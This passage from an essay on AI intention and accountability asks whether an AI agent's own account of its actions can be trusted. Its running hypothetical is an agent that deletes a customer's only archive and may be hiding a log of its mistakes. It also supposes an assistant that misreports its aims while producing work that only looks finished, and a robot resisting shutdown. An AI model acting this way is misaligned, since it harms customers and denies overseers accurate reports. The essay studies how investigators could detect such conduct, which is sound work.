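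Attributing an intention to a system doesn't make it blameworthy. Spiegel (2024) explains in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that Dennett thought every moral agent must be an intentional system, but not every intentional system is a moral agent. An AI agent could be like an infant or a complex animal, which can have aims without being morally responsible. On this view, the agent's word also has no special status, because its statements are part of the behaviour that the attribution has to explain. If it writes "I meant only to free space" while hunting down every copy of the log, the best explanation is that the statement is false.

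### Whether the meaning is the system's own

Keshet argues that only an agent that can make commitments is morally responsible, and that making commitments requires both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own. On this view, language models have neither, so they are not responsible for anything. "Intentionality" here means being about something, which is true of beliefs and perceptions as well as intentions. A state has intrinsic intentionality if it means something to whoever is in it, and derived intentionality if other people supply the meaning. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room has only malfunctioned, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks that a model's output, like the reading, is about something only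 for the people who use it.

Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He imagined a robot built to keep its owner's frozen body safe for centuries, which would have to find power, avoid danger and deal with other robots. Its goals would all derive from the owner's wish to survive. If that makes its intentionality derived, Dennett argued, then human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection built people to preserve their genes. If natural selection has no purposes to pass on, as a critic could reply, then a process without purposes produced creatures whose thoughts mean something to them, and it is hard to see why training could never do the same.

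Keshet's evidence that models lack intrinsic intentionality comes mostly from how they work. He says they learn to predict the next word in human text, without sampling their own outputs during training, and never encounter the things that the words stand for. Neither claim describes current agents well. Developers also train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and an agent that writes a command to delete an archive is connected to a real one, which it can list, read and destroy. Keshet discusses models that process images and sound, but objects that they often neglect these inputs in favour of text. That may well be true, but developers could correct it.

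He also considers functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role. He replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists are talking about how a system's internal states cause one another, so his reply does not fully answer them.

The most important dispute is about responding to reasons. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if everything they do has a cause, provided the cause is a mechanism that responds to reasons. The company could test for something like this by putting a "sole copy" note beside the archive and checking whether the agent then leaves the file alone. Keshet says that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour instead of reasons, but a statistical process could still reliably produce different behaviour when there is a good reason for it. He also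 requires the agent to recognise the reason as a reason and to endorse what it does, which the note test cannot establish. His example is a model that says people ought to keep promises and elsewhere justifies breaking one, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Whether a model has that capacity is partly an empirical question, because someone could show it both statements and see what it does.

Keshet's argument is therefore stronger against blaming an agent than against attributing aims to it. A company could agree that the agent cannot be held responsible for the deletion and still need to know whether it was hiding its log. But on his view, the agent does not mean anything by "I meant only to free space," so readers cannot defer to that statement as they would to a person's word.

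### Evaluating conduct without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that people can evaluate what a system does without deciding whether it has mental states. In their view, whether something counts as an agent depends on which of its features an observer chooses to consider. At a suitable level of description, an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an immediate outside cause, and can change the rules by which it does so. They defined a moral agent as an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil, a definition that an artificial system can meet without having a mind.

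They distinguished being the source of a good or evil from being responsible for it. A rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of something good, but the dog treats the search as a game and deserves no moral credit. Similarly, engineers can modify, disconnect or delete a harmful program without supposing that it deserves punishment.

Critics can fairly object that this definition of "moral agent" departs from ordinary use, because most people use the phrase for beings that can deserve blame. The objection doesn't defeat the practical proposal, but engineers still need to know what to correct. An extra checking step might be enough for a careless agent, but an agent that hides its mistakes might learn to get around the check. Even evaluators who start from conduct soon need a hypothesis about what the agent is aiming at, if only to predict its behavior.

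### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, gave two arguments against autonomous weapons. The first is that machines can only follow rules, and nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules. The second is that even a weapon that always picked the right target would not pick it for the right reasons, because it does not act for reasons at all. They compared such a weapon with a sociopathic soldier and a racist soldier who kill only legitimate enemies. People are uneasy about sending either man to war, even if he would behave exactly like a good soldier. They argued that if his reasons explain the unease, people should also be uneasy about the weapon.

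The argument depends on what it takes to act for a reason. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that it takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require some form of consciousness. Other philosophers set a lower standard or expect machines to meet a high one. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes acting according to ethical principles from acting from them, and thinks robots may someday do the latter, at least in limited situations. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats part of the problem as one of engineering: military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so a useful one would have to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A robot that did this would be responding to moral criticism in some sense, though Skerker, Purves and Jenkins could still deny that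 it understood the criticism.

Two of the original three philosophers later conceded that the argument "cuts both ways". As Skerker and colleagues put it, a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, and if most soldiers kill from evil motives, this counts in favour of replacing them. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that, as far as reasons are concerned, a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to ordinary troops who will probably act for a right one. This reply undermines the comparison with the racist soldier, because the weapon has nothing like his hatred. The sociopath is a closer match, but people may distrust him mainly because they doubt that he would keep behaving well in a new situation, which is a worry about his dispositions.

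Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, offers a different counterexample, in which two nations settle a dispute by sending only machines to fight in an area without civilians, having agreed beforehand to accept the result. Madock thinks this war must be permissible because nobody dies, even though the machines do not act for the right reasons. The example refutes an absolute ban. But Purves and his co-authors claimed only that there is a strong reason against using such weapons to make decisions about life and death, and that other considerations could outweigh it. The example hardly tests that claim, because no lives are at stake in the war Madock imagines.

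Their own paper contains a more awkward case. They accepted that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face a moral objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the first would choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons. On this view, the mine has enough agency to make a choice but not enough to have a reason for it. Dennett would not accept this distinction, because the evidence that the mine is choosing soldiers is also evidence about why it fires.

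### Rules that apply only to agents

In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves (2017) argued that moral constraints apply only to agents and that robots are not agents. Moral constraints forbid certain acts even when those acts would produce a better outcome. Many people believe, for example, that a person may not push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. If a gust of wind blew the man off, nobody would say that the wind had used him as a means, and people might reasonably be glad that one had died instead of five. If a robot is like the wind, the distinction between harming someone as a means and harming him as a side effect does not apply to it, so its intentions cannot affect whether its actions are permissible.

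The obvious reply is that moral constraints apply to the people who program robots, even if they do not apply to the programs. Someone who rolls a boulder onto a man is not excused because boulders have no duties. Talbot and his co-authors argue separately that a self-driving car will very rarely have to choose between respecting someone's rights and producing the best outcome, so the risk its programmer imposes of violating rights is small. If constraints against imposing a risk weaken disproportionately as the risk gets smaller, the programmer may be able to ignore them.

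Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, agree that today's machines are not moral agents but doubt the argument from probability. They would be surprised if reasons to avoid harm varied with probability differently from reasons to provide benefits. The argument also covers fewer cases than it seems to. If each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of facing such a choice and a company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none ever faces one is only about 0.0045 per cent.

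Francis and Karhu think that programming a machine means giving it a disposition, and that it can be permissible to give a machine a disposition to do what a person may not do. Suppose a police department publicly programs its robots to respond to any kidnapping with lethal force, even though this would kill the hostages. If everyone knows about the policy, there may be no kidnappings. Francis and Karhu think the programming may be permissible, although it would be wrong for a human operator to order such an attack. A robot could describe its objective accurately without mentioning deterrence, because deterrence was the department's purpose and need not appear in the robot's instructions.

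### Why a person's word usually stands

Even if an agent has intentions, at least in Dennett's sense, that does not settle whether anyone should take its word for what they are. The answer depends on why people take one another's word about their intentions.

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. A woman pumping water does not have to watch her arms to know that she is pumping. Anscombe illustrated the point with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists might be identical, but the man's list guides his shopping, while the detective's records it. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake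 is in the detective's record. An intention is like the shopper's list, and on Anscombe's account a person's knowledge of what she is doing helps to bring the action about.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that people normally answer questions about their own beliefs and intentions by making up their minds. Someone asked whether she believes it will rain thinks about the weather, and someone asked whether she intends to go to a party thinks about whether to go. Moran calls such an answer an avowal, and thinks it has authority because the attitude is hers to settle. A patient who says she resents her brother because her analyst told her so may be right, but she is not avowing resentment.

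However, an avowal is not a prediction. Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. He is entitled to say what he has decided, but anyone who wants to know what he will do should also look at whether he kept his earlier resolutions.

Peter Carruthers denies that people have direct access to their decisions. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people interpret themselves with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others. They usually have more evidence about themselves, including mental images and inner speech, but they can still misread it, and he cites experiments in which people sincerely misstate their own reasons. Carruthers does not think saying "I'll call her tonight" to oneself is a decision. It leads to a call only if the person takes it as a decision and wants to do what they have decided.

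### What could carry over to a model

Like the shopper's list, an AI agent's stated plan can help cause the action it describes, because the plan is in the transcript when the model computes its next command. But the plan may also have no effect, because the computation that produced it might have led to the same command even if the agent had not written the plan down.

The other part of Anscombe's account is harder to apply to an AI model. At each later step, the model processes its plan together with the rest of the transcript, including text that other people wrote. If someone secretly changed "keep the archive" to "delete the archive", the model might follow the new version. A shopper who found a forged item on her list would probably notice that she had never meant to buy it. Experiments on introspection are needed to determine whether a model can notice anything comparable.

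Moran's account fits a model surprisingly well in some respects. If the company asks the agent whether it will look for a second copy before deleting a file, the agent is likely to consider whether it ought to and then write "yes". This answer is no use as a report of an existing intention, but people do not always report existing intentions either. The answer has some of the authority of an avowal if it governs what the agent does, so that the agent looks for second copies and would not have done so otherwise. Moran also expects a person to be answerable for the attitude she avows, and Keshet would say that a model cannot be.

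Carruthers's account is the easiest to apply to AI systems, since a model that explains itself by rereading the transcript is interpreting its own words. But this removes most of the reason to defer to the model's explanation, because the company can read its chain of thought, whereas nobody else can hear a person's inner speech. Unless the model also has access to its own internal states, a careful investigator with the full transcript has much the same evidence and less reason to favour a flattering interpretation.

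### Whose intention the text reports

The same network can write as a pirate, a tired nurse or a software assistant. Developers train it to write as one assistant by default, usually with a name and a consistent manner. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested thinking of this assistant as a character that the model plays. On this view, it is unclear whether the "I" in "I meant only to free space" refers to the model or the character.

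A sentence about an AI agent's intentions may describe a character the agent plays, and be true in the way that it is true that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. But the character's motives do not seem to be enough to assess the agent's actions, because the agent's commands have effects outside the story, such as deleting someone's files. Similarly, if the actor playing Macbeth really stabs the actor playing the king, the police will want to know the actor's motives, not just Macbeth's.

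The comparison fails because the actor has his own plans offstage, which explain why he took the part and what he will do after the performance. There may be nothing like this behind a model's character. If the model's statements and commands fit the same aims in every situation anyone tries, Dennett would have no reason to look for different aims behind them. The character's intentions would then be the system's intentions for every practical purpose.

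The character's intentions could also differ from what the network tends to do. Suppose training rewarded the network for work that looked finished to human raters. The assistant might say it was trying to protect the customer's data, while the network reliably produced whatever would make the task look complete. The statement would then describe the character fairly well but be a poor guide to the system. The company could discover this only from cases in which protecting the data and appearing to finish the job required different actions.

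An AI system might also have no definite intention to report. Shanahan and his co-authors discussed a game of twenty questions in which the model says it has thought of an object. When the user gives up, the model names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits, so it need not have had a particular object in mind. The agent's explanation of the deletion might vary in the same way. To check, the company could return to the same point in the transcript and ask for the reason 20 times. If the agent mentions disk space, then tidiness, then a suspected duplicate, no single answer deserves much trust. Getting the same answer every time would be less informative, since a model can be consistently wrong.

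### When a stated plan is a commitment

Companies show that a commitment doesn't have to be held by a single mind. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, says that someone is responsible for an action only if they control it, aim at it, and know what they are doing and what harm will follow. A company can meet the second condition through its policies, budgets, roles and operational plans. The philosopher Kendy Hess, whom he quotes, describes these as commitments about fact and value that reliably guide what the company does. An approved plan to build a factory therefore helps make it true that the company intends to build one, but not if nobody funds the plan and every department ignores it.

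An agent's stated plan could count as a commitment in the same practical sense if it met four conditions:

1. The agent states the plan before acting, and specifically enough that it could break it. "I will be careful" is too vague, but "I will confirm that a second copy exists before deleting anything" is not.
2. The plan makes a difference to what the agent does. If the company removes the sentence or reverses it and runs the agent again, the agent should behave differently.
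3. The agent keeps to the plan when this is inconvenient, for instance when the disk is nearly full, and gives it up only for a new reason that it states.
4. The agent treats a departure from the plan as a mistake in its conduct. If it finds that it has deleted a file without checking, it restores the file or tells the company, and does not rewrite the plan to match.

The third condition comes from Bratman's account of intention and the fourth from Anscombe's example of the shopper. Long tasks make both harder to meet, because a plan may disappear when the software summarises the transcript, and later instructions may lead the model to write as a different character. The company has to establish all but the first condition by watching and rerunning the agent, so the agent's word alone cannot show that a plan meets them all.

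Meeting the conditions would not make the agent blameworthy for breaking its commitment. Courtenage argues that designers determine the beliefs and desires on which a machine acts, so the machine is excused, as a covertly manipulated person would be. This excuse does not apply to companies, because their decisions depend on their human members. He allows that a machine designed loosely enough might be free enough to be responsible, but does not claim that any existing machine is.

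A commitment also covers only what the agent aims to do. Consistently looking for second copies can make it true that an agent intends to preserve the customer's records, but not that it expected nobody to need the archive. That part of its statement describes a belief, and whether the agent was reckless or caused the loss knowingly depends on such beliefs.

An explanation the agent gives after the deletion cannot meet the conditions even for the agent's aims. It comes too late to guide the deletion, so the agent can neither follow it nor depart from it, and the company cannot change it to see whether the agent would have acted differently. If the explanation and the deletion do not match, the explanation has to be corrected, as with the detective's record.

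## Definitions of intention that do not rely on the agent's word

Investigators can correct an agent's explanation only if they have another way to find out what it intended. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of intention that might provide one. Most start from the idea that nobody has a reason to work for something they will get anyway. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow without her, she would no longer want to water them.

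### Causal models, policies and utilities

A causal model consists of variables and equations that fix the value of each variable given the others. In the archive case, the variables could record whether the agent deletes the file, how much free space the disk has and whether the customer's records survive. One equation would make the records survive if the agent leaves the file alone or a second copy exists. Nothing in the model determines whether there is a second copy, so an agent that doesn't know has to assign a probability to each possibility. People can also use the model to work out the effects of an intervention, which replaces one equation with a fixed value. For example, they can set the free space to "plenty" whatever the agent does and see what else changes.

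A policy specifies an action for every situation the agent might face, such as deleting the largest file when the disk is nearly full. A utility function assigns a number to every complete outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. Definitions of intention that use these terms usually assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

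### Blameworthiness by degrees

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blameworthiness separately from intention. They begin with how much more likely an action a makes a bad outcome φ than some alternative action a′ would:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

Here P(φ if a) is the probability, before anyone acts, that doing a would lead to φ. If the alternative would have made the outcome more likely, the difference is negative and δ is zero. They then reduce the figure if the alternative was costly:

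db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

The terms c(a) and c(a′) are the expected costs of the two actions, such as effort, time or danger. The evaluator chooses N, a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less the cost of the alternative counts as an excuse. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, written db(a, φ), is the maximum of db(a, a′, φ) over all alternatives a′.

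Suppose that deleting the archive unchecked has a cost of 0 for the agent and a 30 per cent chance of destroying the customer's only copy. The only alternative, checking first, has a cost of 1 and cuts the chance to 2 per cent. With N set at 10, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.28 × 9/10, or about 0.25. If the check took all night and had a cost of 8, the degree would be 0.28 × 2/10, or about 0.06. The same reasoning explains why we don't much blame a man for letting someone die if he could have saved him only by giving up his own life.

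The formula for blameworthiness does not include intention. Under it, someone who diverts a trolley away from five people and kills one is fully blameworthy for that death, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that others would call this responsibility rather than blame. The formula gives a stranger result in a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, intending to kill him. Unknown to Jones, Black was ready to persuade him to shoot Smith if he didn't use the poison. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, partly because such certainty is unrealistic, and they leave open how to combine blameworthiness with intention in an overall judgement.

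The evaluator also has to decide whose probabilities to use. A driver who has drunk several beers may honestly think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may think a drug safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the doctor should have had. If the company does the same, it can leave the agent's claim "I did not expect anyone to need the file" out of the calculation. But it would then reach the same result for the agent that read the "sole copy" note and the agent that never opened it, and most people think the first agent is worse.

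### When an agent intends an outcome

Intention depends on the agent's actual reasons, so here the evaluator has to use the agent's own probabilities and utilities. Let O be a variable, such as the amount of free space. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the agent intends to affect O by doing a if some set of variables O′ that includes O meets this condition:

EU(a) ≤ the highest EU(a′, with O′ set as a would set it) for any a′ in REF(a)

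and no smaller part of O′ meets it. EU stands for expected utility, and REF(a), the reference set, contains the alternatives with which the evaluator compares a. In other words, once the agent is guaranteed a's effects on O′, it could do something else and be at least as well off.

The definition uses a set of variables because an agent can have several reasons for one action. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus and Sibella, and either death alone would be reason enough. If one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. He would lose his reason to plant it only if both deaths were guaranteed, so the definition counts both as intended. It requires the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason if guaranteed, which excludes the death of a waiter who doesn't matter to him.

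A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but she does not intend him to die, even if he does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular result only if it thinks that result possible and no other possible result would be better for the agent. One odd consequence is that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" would be a better word.

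Ward and colleagues found a more serious problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose, for example, that a recommender system shows a user addictive videos to keep him watching. Sometimes he falls asleep with the app running. The system cannot influence whether this happens, but it gets the highest possible score when it does. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends him to keep watching only when he is asleep, because that is the best result. Ward and colleagues fix this by asking which outcomes the agent acts to produce, and in which circumstances. They prove that, on their definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own causal model.

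### The garage case

In the simplest form of Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent as the one it chose, once that other action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In their main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. They give no numbers, so suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the effort and risk of starting the fire reduce that by 10, and he doesn't care about the car.

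1. If Bob burns the garage, he gets 100 − 10 + 0 = 90. If he doesn't, he gets 0. So he burns it.
2. Now guarantee the payout whatever he does. If he leaves the garage alone he gets 100, which is better than 90. He no longer has a reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the payout.
3. Guarantee the destruction of the car instead. If he leaves the garage alone he still gets 0, which is worse than 90, so he would start the fire anyway. The car's destruction was not his reason.
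4. Guarantee both. Leaving the garage alone is worth 100 again, but guaranteeing the payout was enough by itself. The car is not part of the smallest set, so he did not intend to destroy it.

Bob also intends the garage to burn, as a means to the payout. If lightning were certain to burn it down, he would collect 100 without having to strike a match. Similarly, a robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, if it needs to do these things to succeed.

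Suppose instead that Bob dislikes Alice, and destroying her car is worth 20 to him. Burning the garage is then worth 110. Leaving it alone is worth 100 if only the payout is guaranteed, 20 if only the car's destruction is guaranteed, and 120 if both are. Only guaranteeing both would stop him, so he intends both. If destroying the car is worth only 5, burning is worth 95, a guaranteed payout is enough to stop him, and the car is again a side effect, though one he enjoys. The threshold is 10, the cost of starting the fire, which is reasonable because below it he would never have started a fire just to spite Alice. But this makes whether he intended to destroy her car depend on exactly how much he dislikes her.

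Bob is culpable even if he did not intend to destroy the car. He was practically certain it would burn, so in the *Model Penal Code*'s terms he destroyed it knowingly. Ward and colleagues say they define only direct intent, which excludes side effects the agent does not want. By their definition, someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it does not intend to kill the passengers. A company that used the definition to investigate its agent would have to find out separately what the agent expected to happen.

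### Testing for intention by changing the situation

Nobody can look up an AI agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. An observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and guaranteeing less would not have caused the change, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses optimally under every possible change to its situation and prefers one policy to another only if the first gives it strictly more utility.

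The company could use this test on the archive without asking the agent why it deleted it. It might add a large empty disk before the agent starts. If the agent then leaves the archive alone, it probably deleted the archive to free space. If it still deletes the archive, the company could run the agent again after showing it that managers have already read the log of its mistakes. If the agent now leaves the archive alone, it was probably trying to hide the log.

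On this definition, even a thermostat that switches off the heating when the sun warms the room would intend the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers a very broad range of systems. They think it suits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent, a view Dennett would probably share.

Ward and colleagues applied the test to systems that are now old. One was an agent that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent carried on to the end even when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so the coin alone was not its reason for going there. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it. By this test,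 only the second agent intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues did not check every combination of outcomes, as the full definition requires, because there are too many.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user said that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call emergency services. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it told him to chew the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to seek medical help. In another test, they gave it the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped hinting if the user had already said the word, but not if he had said "apple". These were single exchanges, and a proper test would repeat each one many times.

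In one example, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive. GPT-4 did so, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach him to make explosives, because guaranteeing that he had this knowledge changed its behaviour.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence made it prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. In that case, they think it may have taught him intentionally. GPT-4's two answers do not show which explanation is correct.

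*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to an algorithm's design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This is a reasonable way to assess designers, but an agent may have aims its designers did not have. The first CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the end of the level, although its designers wanted it to collect the coin.

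### Scoring a policy

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, take a different approach. They need no utility function, only the agent's policy and a model that gives the probability of each next situation after every possible action. Software then calculates three probabilities of reaching the event under investigation, such as a collision. P(max) is the probability if the agent did everything it could to cause the event, P(min) is the probability if it did everything it could to avoid it, and P(agent) is the probability under its actual policy. Two scores follow:

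scope of agency = P(max) − P(min)

intention quotient = [P(agent) − P(min)] / [P(max) − P(min)]

The scope of agency measures how much the agent could affect the probability of an event. The intention quotient measures how close the agent came to doing everything it could to cause that event. If the agent could make the probability as high as 0.9 or as low as 0.1, and its actual behavior made it 0.7, the scope of agency would be 0.8 and the intention quotient 0.75. For a sequence of situations, the method averages the scope of agency and gives more weight to the quotients from situations in which the agent had more influence.

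The researchers tested their method on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck had blocked its view. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence that the car was acting intentionally and one of at most 0.25 as evidence that it was not, provided the scope of agency was at least 0.5. The original sequence gave a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to change what happened. The software therefore generated variants with a different road surface, a more or less cautious pedestrian, or no truck. Over 21 sequences, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope just reached 0.50, so the researchers concluded that they had evidence of intentional behaviour.

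Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), explains that this was the right answer because the researchers had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. A cautious driver scored 0.14. A reckless driver, which ignored the pedestrian completely, scored 0.53, and its result was still inconclusive after 100 sequences. Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and accepts that a thorough validation would have to compare the scores with people's judgements.

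However, the method does not separate aims from side effects. Bob's policy is to burn the garage, which is certain to destroy Alice's car, and the car would survive if he did nothing. So P(max) and P(agent) are both 1 and P(min) is 0, which is the highest possible score for intentionally destroying the car. To tell whether this was his aim, an investigator would have to park the car across the street and see whether Bob went after it. An expert could propose such a scenario, but the automatic procedures keep only sequences that end in the event, so they would discard one in which the car survived.

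### Where the beliefs and utilities come from

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention takes the agent's probabilities and utilities as inputs. If the company gets these from the agent's statement, it is relying on the agent's word again. Bob can get the car classified as a side effect just by saying that he has nothing against Alice, and the arithmetic will be correct even if he is lying.

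The alternative is to infer beliefs and utilities from behaviour, but different combinations of them can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two agents each assign a utility of 10 to freeing disk space by deleting the file. One thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the customer will lose the records, and assigns that loss a utility of −100. The other thinks the chance is 50 per cent, but assigns the loss a utility of only −2. Deleting the file has an expected utility of 10 − 1 = 9 for both, so both delete it. The company cannot tell from the deletion alone whether its agent cared about the customer and thought the risk was tiny, or hardly cared and thought the loss was as likely as not.

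Changing the situation can help distinguish the two agents. If the company adds a note that convinces both agents that the file is the only copy, deleting it is worth 10 − 100 = −90 to the first and 10 − 2 = 8 to the second, so the first will keep the file and the second will still delete it. The company can run this comparison by resampling from the point just before the deletion.

But this inference assumes that the note changes only what the agent believes. The original note also included the instruction "do not remove", which an agent that cared nothing for the customer might obey. A note with only "sole copy" would be a better test, although even that might remind a model that developers reward caution. The C-4 exchange has the same problem, since the added sentence could have changed either GPT-4's beliefs or its priorities.

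In his thesis, Cano Córdoba also describes a self-driving car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80, and so accelerates to 80 km/h in slow zones. By his method the car shows evidence of speeding intentionally, though it is only trying to drive at the limit. He replies that the flaw is systematic and that the car behaves the same as an intentionally harmful one. This is a good reply if the question is whether to take the car off the road, but it doesn't help engineers decide whether to fix the camera or the car's objective. They could find out by showing the car a limit of 50, which it should obey if it only confuses 30 with 80.

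Investigators can infer more from an agent's behaviour when they can observe it in more situations. Ward and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt's result that if an agent adapts optimally to changes in its situation, its behaviour is enough to infer the correct causal model of its environment. In practice, investigators see far fewer changes than this result requires, and agents do not adapt optimally. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derives bounds on what the agent will do in new environments. The paper describes these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone. If past behaviour is consistent with several future actions, the company may have to observe its agent in the new situation to find out what it will do.

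### Closeness and the choice of alternatives

Formal definitions still face the closeness problem, but they show that it arises in the choice of variables. In the Loop case, the trolley will stop before it reaches the five people only if it hits the man on the side track. If the causal model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, she intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if she cannot imagine hitting him without killing him. That test seems too lenient on people who can imagine unlikely outcomes. Terror Bomber can easily imagine civilians who only seem dead, so the definition would imply that he does not intend to kill them.

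The choice of reference set creates a similar problem. In one of their examples, an agent can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, or save George, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to him, the shoes are worth 10.5, and either rescue reduces the total by 1. He saves George, because that is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth only 8.5. If the evaluator compares this only with doing nothing, he intended to save George. If she also includes saving Tom and Jim, because she thinks it was the moral choice, he intended to protect his shoes as well. The second result matches most people's reaction, but it makes his intention depend partly on her moral views. A usable test of intention has to avoid this circularity.

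### Agents that make mistakes or have inconsistent preferences

The utility-based definitions work well for agents with false beliefs because they use the agent's own causal model. If Bob wrongly thinks that his policy covers arson, he still intends to collect the payout. But the definitions can give the wrong result when agents act against their own preferences. Suppose the fire would cost Bob 150 and he knows that it isn't worth it, but he lights it anyway in a moment of weakness. Burning the garage is worth −50 to him and leaving it alone is worth 0. Leaving it alone is already better, so the smallest set of outcomes that would have to be guaranteed to make it as good as burning is empty. The definitions therefore imply that Bob intended nothing, although he plainly lit the fire to get the money.

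Cano Córdoba and colleagues avoid this result by measuring how close an agent's policy is to the best policy for causing the event. An agent can still score highly if it falls short because its training ended too soon, it is balancing several goals, or it learned in a slightly different environment. Middling scores, however, are ambiguous. Cano Córdoba suggests that they can indicate recklessness or negligence, but an agent that was trying to hit the pedestrian and was bad at it could also score 0.53.

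Utility-based definitions of intention give no answer when an agent's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose an agent prefers deleting the archive to compressing it, compressing it to leaving it alone, and leaving it alone to deleting it. No utility function fits these preferences, because the utility of deletion would have to be higher than itself. Language models may often have inconsistent preferences, since a small change in wording can change what they choose.

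Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities, and suggest investigating sets of probabilities or rules other than maximising expected utility. The company could extend this idea to utilities. It would collect every combination of beliefs and preferences that fits the agent's behaviour reasonably well, and conclude that the agent intended an outcome only if every combination implies that it did. This could often rule out some intentions. For example, if the agent leaves the archive alone whenever the disk has enough space, few plausible combinations will include a desire to destroy the customer's records for its own sake. But many of them may still differ on how likely the agent thought the loss was, which the company needs to know to decide whether the agent was reckless.

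## Experiments on whether stated reasons match the causes of an answer

An investigator who cannot tell from an agent's behaviour what it believed or wanted may turn back to the reasons it gave. Researchers can test such reasons by introducing a cause themselves, confirming that it changed what the subject did, and checking whether the subject's explanation mentions it. Psychologists did this with people decades before anyone did it with language models.

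### People explaining their own choices

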